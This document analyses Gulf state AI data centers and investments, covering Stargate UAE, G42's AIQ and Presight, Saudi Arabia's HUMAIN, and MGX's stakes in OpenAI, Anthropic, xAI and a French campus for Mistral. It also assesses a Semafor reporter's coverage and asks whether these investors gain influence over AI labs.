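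Dispersing the data centers would stop one attack from disabling the whole project. It should do little harm to answering users' questions, which data centers can handle separately. Training a large model is harder to split up because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The practical demands may be a bigger obstacle, since every new site needs its own grid connection, cooling, backup power, air defenses and staff, and Bloch had already called several of these scarce. Building in tunnels and mountains would presumably slow construction even more.

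The war has not stopped construction. State-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to the Saudi daily Al-Eqtisadiah in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Sam Altman called off a visit to Abu Dhabi around June but came on 2 November.

### Customers at home and abroad

Altman's visit produced four agreements, which Stanciuc (2026) described in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. In one project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the government's rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions. The models run on chips inside the UAE, though Stanciuc does not say which data centers. G42's subsidiary Inception42 also signed a five-year deal to bring OpenAI's models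 to government, businesses and schools.

Mubadala also signed, and will use AI to analyse investments. It had been waiting for local computing power, which it has to use for compliance reasons. "We needed it yesterday," its head of AI enablement, Aidan Millar, told Warner's editor, Mohammed Sergie, in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala says needs more compute to power AI push* (2025). Mubadala expected to be one of Stargate UAE's first users.

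All of these customers are in the UAE, and many belong to the state. The export business that G42's Peng Xiao talks about is much less certain. He has said the infrastructure could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes points out that this is a potential audience and that G42's announcement of the project names no overseas customers. The figure is probably just the "nearly half of the global population" that lives within 2,000 miles.

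AIQ, a G42-linked company that Warner has covered, gives an idea of what Abu Dhabi can sell abroad. It makes AI systems for oil and gas producers. Her author page at The National lists a 7 October 2020 story on its founding by G42 and the state oil company ADNOC, which took 60 per cent. According to JPT's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ*, the owners later brought in Presight, a G42 company listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, which took 51 per cent and left ADNOC with 49.

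In June 2026 Warner interviewed AIQ's chief executive, Dennis Jol, on stage at Semafor Gulf Live. He said AIQ wanted to sell first in the United States, and then in the North Sea, Canada's tar sands and developing countries with close ties to the UAE, according to Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (2026). AIQ's software uses cameras to check that workers are wearing safety equipment, shuts down machines to prevent accidents and models the rock underground to decide which wells to pump. Jol said AIQ had developed 200 uses for AI at ADNOC. Semafor corrected this number after publication, and the summary on Warner's author page gave it as nearly 300.

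Semafor and The National had reported on AIQ's plans before the interview. In March 2025, a Semafor scoop described talks about selling abroad in countries where Presight had contracts, such as Albania, Angola and Kazakhstan. In April, The National reported AIQ's interest in the United States and Canada, and Jol said he was negotiating final terms in a country he would not name. Neither Semafor article names a foreign customer. AIQ's large confirmed deal is a $340 million contract with ADNOC, which owns almost half of the company. Both Semafor articles include the claim that AIQ's tools cut some projects from weeks to hours, attributed first to ADNOC and then to Jol, both of whom have a stake in AIQ.

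Presight has more to show. In a newsletter item under her own name in April 2025, Warner reported in Semafor (2025) that it had government contracts in Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Albania and Jordan. She interviewed its chief operating officer, Adel Alsharji, and gave contract values:

- a $190 million "smart city" project in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, where about 30 employees also manage the building of a government supercomputer
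- a 13-year deal worth $480 million with SOCAR, Azerbaijan's oil and gas company, which comes to about $37 million a year

These are real exports, but the buyers are governments and a state company in places where American competitors are probably less dominant. Alsharji also hoped for deals in the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Contracts like Presight's depend on ties between governments, so an American oil producer choosing AIQ's software would be stronger evidence that the products can compete without those ties.

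### Saudi Arabia and HUMAIN

Warner appears to have written little about Saudi AI. None of the 18 stories on her Semafor author page in June 2026 is about it, and the Saudi stories on her 2020 page at The National are about a tourist resort and a venture capital fund.

In September, her colleague Matthew Martin, Semafor's Saudi Arabia bureau chief, first reported in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (2026) that HUMAIN would launch a large global venture capital fund this year and was "hardening" its data centers against the war. HUMAIN had already begun to invest on a smaller scale, buying a stake in August in MOZN, a Riyadh company whose software detects financial crime, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). Days after the fund story, Martin reported in *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026) that the company's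 chief executive was hiring a team for a stock market listing. HUMAIN has not set a date or size for the listing, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

HUMAIN plans 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Al-Eqtisadiah gives a figure of more than 6 gigawatts without a date, so 3 gigawatts may be an interim target. In November the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of HUMAIN and agreed to put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. At Epoch's cost per megawatt for Stargate UAE, Aramco's cash would pay for about 70 megawatts, and the full 3 gigawatts would cost well over $100 billion. HUMAIN can borrow, and some customers may bring their own chips, but most of the money has to come from elsewhere. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the company was seeking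 an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

Chips are a further limit, because the United States has approved only enough for HUMAIN to fill about 100 megawatts. Hancock (2026) noted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that the company may also struggle to find customers and to build its projects in the right order. Of the HUMAIN partners that Arab News lists, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco mostly sell equipment to data centers, while Amazon's cloud business and xAI are more likely to pay for space in them.

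## Gulf state money in American and European AI companies

The Gulf states are also buying shares in the companies that will use their data centers. MGX owns part of OpenAI, which will help operate Stargate UAE, and MGX's first fund has invested in Khazna, which is building the site, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*.

### How MGX invests and who decides

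Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments. Quartz (2026) reported that the backers came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, with Mubadala and G42 as anchor investors. Because MGX also invests other people's money, the summary on Warner's Semafor author page that calls it a sovereign wealth fund is slightly too simple.

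MGX's outside backers probably have little say over what it buys, because investors in such funds usually let the manager choose the deals. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX's board, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, is vice-chairman. In 2025 the board "reviewed and endorsed" a series of large investments, including one in OpenAI, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

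MGX tends to invest in stages, buying more shares when a private company raises a new round of funding. It has added to its first OpenAI investment five times, most recently as a co-lead of the $122 billion round of March 2026, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Lead investors usually help set the price and terms, so MGX probably put in a substantial sum. It also joined a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which later merged with his rocket company SpaceX.

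### The Anthropic stake

On 1 June 2026, Warner reported on MGX's part in a $65 billion round at Anthropic in a short Semafor item, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The item summarized a public announcement, and Warner added that MGX held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that this gave the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state.

The round valued Anthropic at $965 billion "post-money", meaning that the figure includes the new $65 billion (Reddy, 2026, *MGX boosts investment in Anthropic with Series H participation*). The round's investors together therefore bought about 6.7 per cent of the company (65/965), and MGX bought part of that. An investor that put in $1 billion would have received about 0.1 per cent. MGX's announcement, as The National quoted it, included neither the amount MGX invested nor any mention of voting rights.

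Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November gives a better idea of MGX's whole stake. Varghese (2026) reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. MGX also bought more shares in the listing.

MGX's stake must have been worth more than $20 billion, because the gain excludes what it paid for the shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put Anthropic's value at that close at $1.27 trillion, so MGX would have owned at least 1.6 per cent of the company. That minimum falls to about 1.1 per cent if the count includes shares that employees and others can still claim. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock at the lower listing price of $83, according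 to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. The shares fell to $88.91 the next day, which reduced the value of MGX's stake by at least $1.7 billion.

The $20 billion gain is surprisingly large. In February, when Anthropic was raising money at a $380 billion valuation, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions". Each dollar invested then could have grown to at most about $4.60 by the first close, so even $900 million would have gained little more than $3 billion. MGX would have had to supply almost a third of the $65 billion May round to make up the rest.

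More likely, MGX invested far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected, or it already owned shares bought at a lower price. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* said Qatar had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February. But according to Sharjah 24 (2026), MGX's board called the February purchase a "follow-on investment", so MGX had bought in earlier with little publicity.

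### Qatar and Saudi Arabia

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, was a "significant" investor in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). That round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, less than half its February 2026 valuation. The fund had also invested in xAI in December 2024.

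Saudi Arabia's main holding came through HUMAIN. Hancock (2026) reported in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* that it put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round and received SpaceX shares after the merger. Warner's comparison lists no Saudi stake in Anthropic or OpenAI.

Warner gave no sums for any of the three countries, so her ranking seems to rest on how many labs each had backed. The ranking has held up fairly well. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic alone is more than six times what HUMAIN invested in xAI, though the comparison with Qatar is less certain. Other Emirati investors add to the UAE's total. Hancock notes that two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, have owned SpaceX shares since 2022. Judan, a financial company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon, bought a majority of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami firm that has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

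### A campus for Mistral

MGX's largest AI project in Europe is Campus AI, a data center joint venture with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. On 1 June 2026 the partners announced that they would expand from one site near Paris to a planned 3 gigawatts across the country. Warner's summary of the announcement for Semafor put the total investment at €7.5 billion ($8.7 billion). The data centers will use cooling systems that need no water and take power from France's largely nuclear grid. Mistral will be the anchor tenant, the main customer whose commitment makes a building worth financing. Warner wrote that the project would help Mistral try to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

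The €7.5 billion can't be the full cost of 3 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for Stargate UAE, which includes chips, it would pay for about 230 megawatts, less than a tenth of the plan. The figure also conflicts with Akin Gump's *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe’s Largest AI Data* (2025), which cited reports of €8.5 billion for the first campus alone, then planned at 1.4 gigawatts with a first phase due in 2028. Warner doesn't explain the new figure, but it may cover only what the partners have committed so far, leaving out loans and the customers' own chips.

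She also wrote that MGX was doubling its investment in French data centers. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), the partners said that a second site "doubles the initial investment by the consortium and its partners". MGX's own investment may have grown by more or less than that. The UAE had earlier talked of spending up to €50 billion on French data centers, according to *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia Create JV for French AI Campus* (Che, 2025). The announced total is still only 15 per cent of that maximum.

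### The pledge to Washington

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In June 2026 Warner reported for Semafor that Al Mubarak had visited Washington and pledged to speed up investment in technology and energy "despite regional and macroeconomic challenges". He met Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Warner's article draws on Al Mubarak's statement and on figures from the UAE embassy and a business council that promotes trade between the two countries.

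Al Mubarak said the UAE was "exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago", according to The National (2026). That claim seems generous given Warner's figures. The $1.4 trillion commitment would average $140 billion a year, but the business council counted a little over $100 billion in the first year. That count included trade deals as well as investments, and it covered announced rather than actual spending. The UAE could still catch up, since large projects often start slowly, and Warner reported that its decision to leave OPEC should bring in more oil revenue to invest.

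Headline deal values also make the Emirati contribution hard to measure. Warner mentioned the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, by a group that included MGX. BlackRock led the group, so much of that money was presumably not Emirati. In the same article, she wrote that 500 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus would open in 2026, but a few days later she reported the more usual figure of 200 megawatts.

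### Altman's cancelled visit

Warner broke the news on 12 June that Sam Altman had called off a trip to Abu Dhabi planned for that weekend. Her Semafor article, *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026), relied on one person with direct knowledge for the cancellation and two for his planned meetings. OpenAI and Mubadala did not respond to her, and G42 declined to comment.

Warner wrote that the reason was unclear but offered two possible explanations: the region was on edge over the Iran war, and OpenAI had just filed its first papers for a stock market listing. She also observed that Silicon Valley's leaders had been less eager than Wall Street's to appear in Abu Dhabi since the war began.

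Altman probably cancelled for family reasons. On the same day, OpenAI postponed a trip to South Korea that he was due to begin that Sunday, citing personal reasons, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman postpones visit to Korea* (2026). Six days later, *Sam Altman's Korea Visit Canceled* (유, 2026) reported that his child had been born. The birth would explain both cancellations better than the war, which gave him no reason to avoid Seoul. Warner could not have known this when she published, and Altman went to Abu Dhabi in November.

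Altman had planned to meet executives from MGX, G42, Mubadala and ADNOC, and that list is more informative than the cancellation. In January he had met some of Abu Dhabi's state-backed funds while seeking at least $50 billion for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). Like most people with billions to invest, Abu Dhabi's investors can evidently get meetings with the head of a frontier lab.

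### Whether investors gain influence

Warner wrote in June that Anthropic had at first refused Gulf investment "on national security and moral grounds, only to backtrack". She did not quote the company or explain why it changed its mind. Bloomberg's account of the Qatari investment was milder, describing Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". Warner's account implies that the company gave up a principle, while Bloomberg's suggests it may simply have needed more money. Anthropic now names its Gulf investors openly. It said it would spend the proceeds of the May round on computing capacity, which gives a practical reason for raising the money but does not address the moral objection.

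The reassuring view is that a minority investor gets returns and access but no control, and Anthropic's listing papers support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from them that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to protect the company's mission and takes over once enough founders have left. MGX could not outvote the founders even if it bought many more shares. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the listing and raised another $91.6 billion in it, so it could manage without any one investor.

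Investors without votes can still have influence, because AI developers spend so much that they often need to raise money again, and a company that hopes for another investment has a reason not to offend the investor. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than its cash, although it can meet part of that from revenue. The fear is that labs will come to depend on authoritarian governments and gradually stop criticising them, even without being threatened.

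There is little sign so far that Gulf investment has influenced Anthropic's positions. MGX co-led the company's February 2026 funding round, but in October an adviser to the UAE's president was still publicly dismissing Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. This is limited evidence, because outsiders can't see any criticism of an investor's government that a company decides not to publish. Warner's articles show who invested and who planned to meet whom, but they report no case of a lab changing a policy to please a Gulf investor and do not discuss voting rights.

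OpenAI is more exposed to pressure from Abu Dhabi than Anthropic is, because its ties there include a data center as well as shares. If MGX sold its Anthropic stake, Anthropic's share price might fall for a while, but Claude would keep running. In a dispute with OpenAI, the UAE could shut the company out of Stargate UAE, since it controls the land and the electricity supply. The first 200 megawatts are probably too small a part of OpenAI's computing power for this to be a serious threat, but the threat would grow as the campus expanded.

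American regulators provide some check on these relationships. Warner noted in the Altman article that they had flagged Cerebras's ties to G42 as a possible national security concern, and that the company did not go public until May 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees the money as an advantage for the United States. Hancock quotes him calling the Gulf's appetite for AI investment "an external accelerator". He may well be right that it helps America build faster, but the labs could also be growing too dependent on it.
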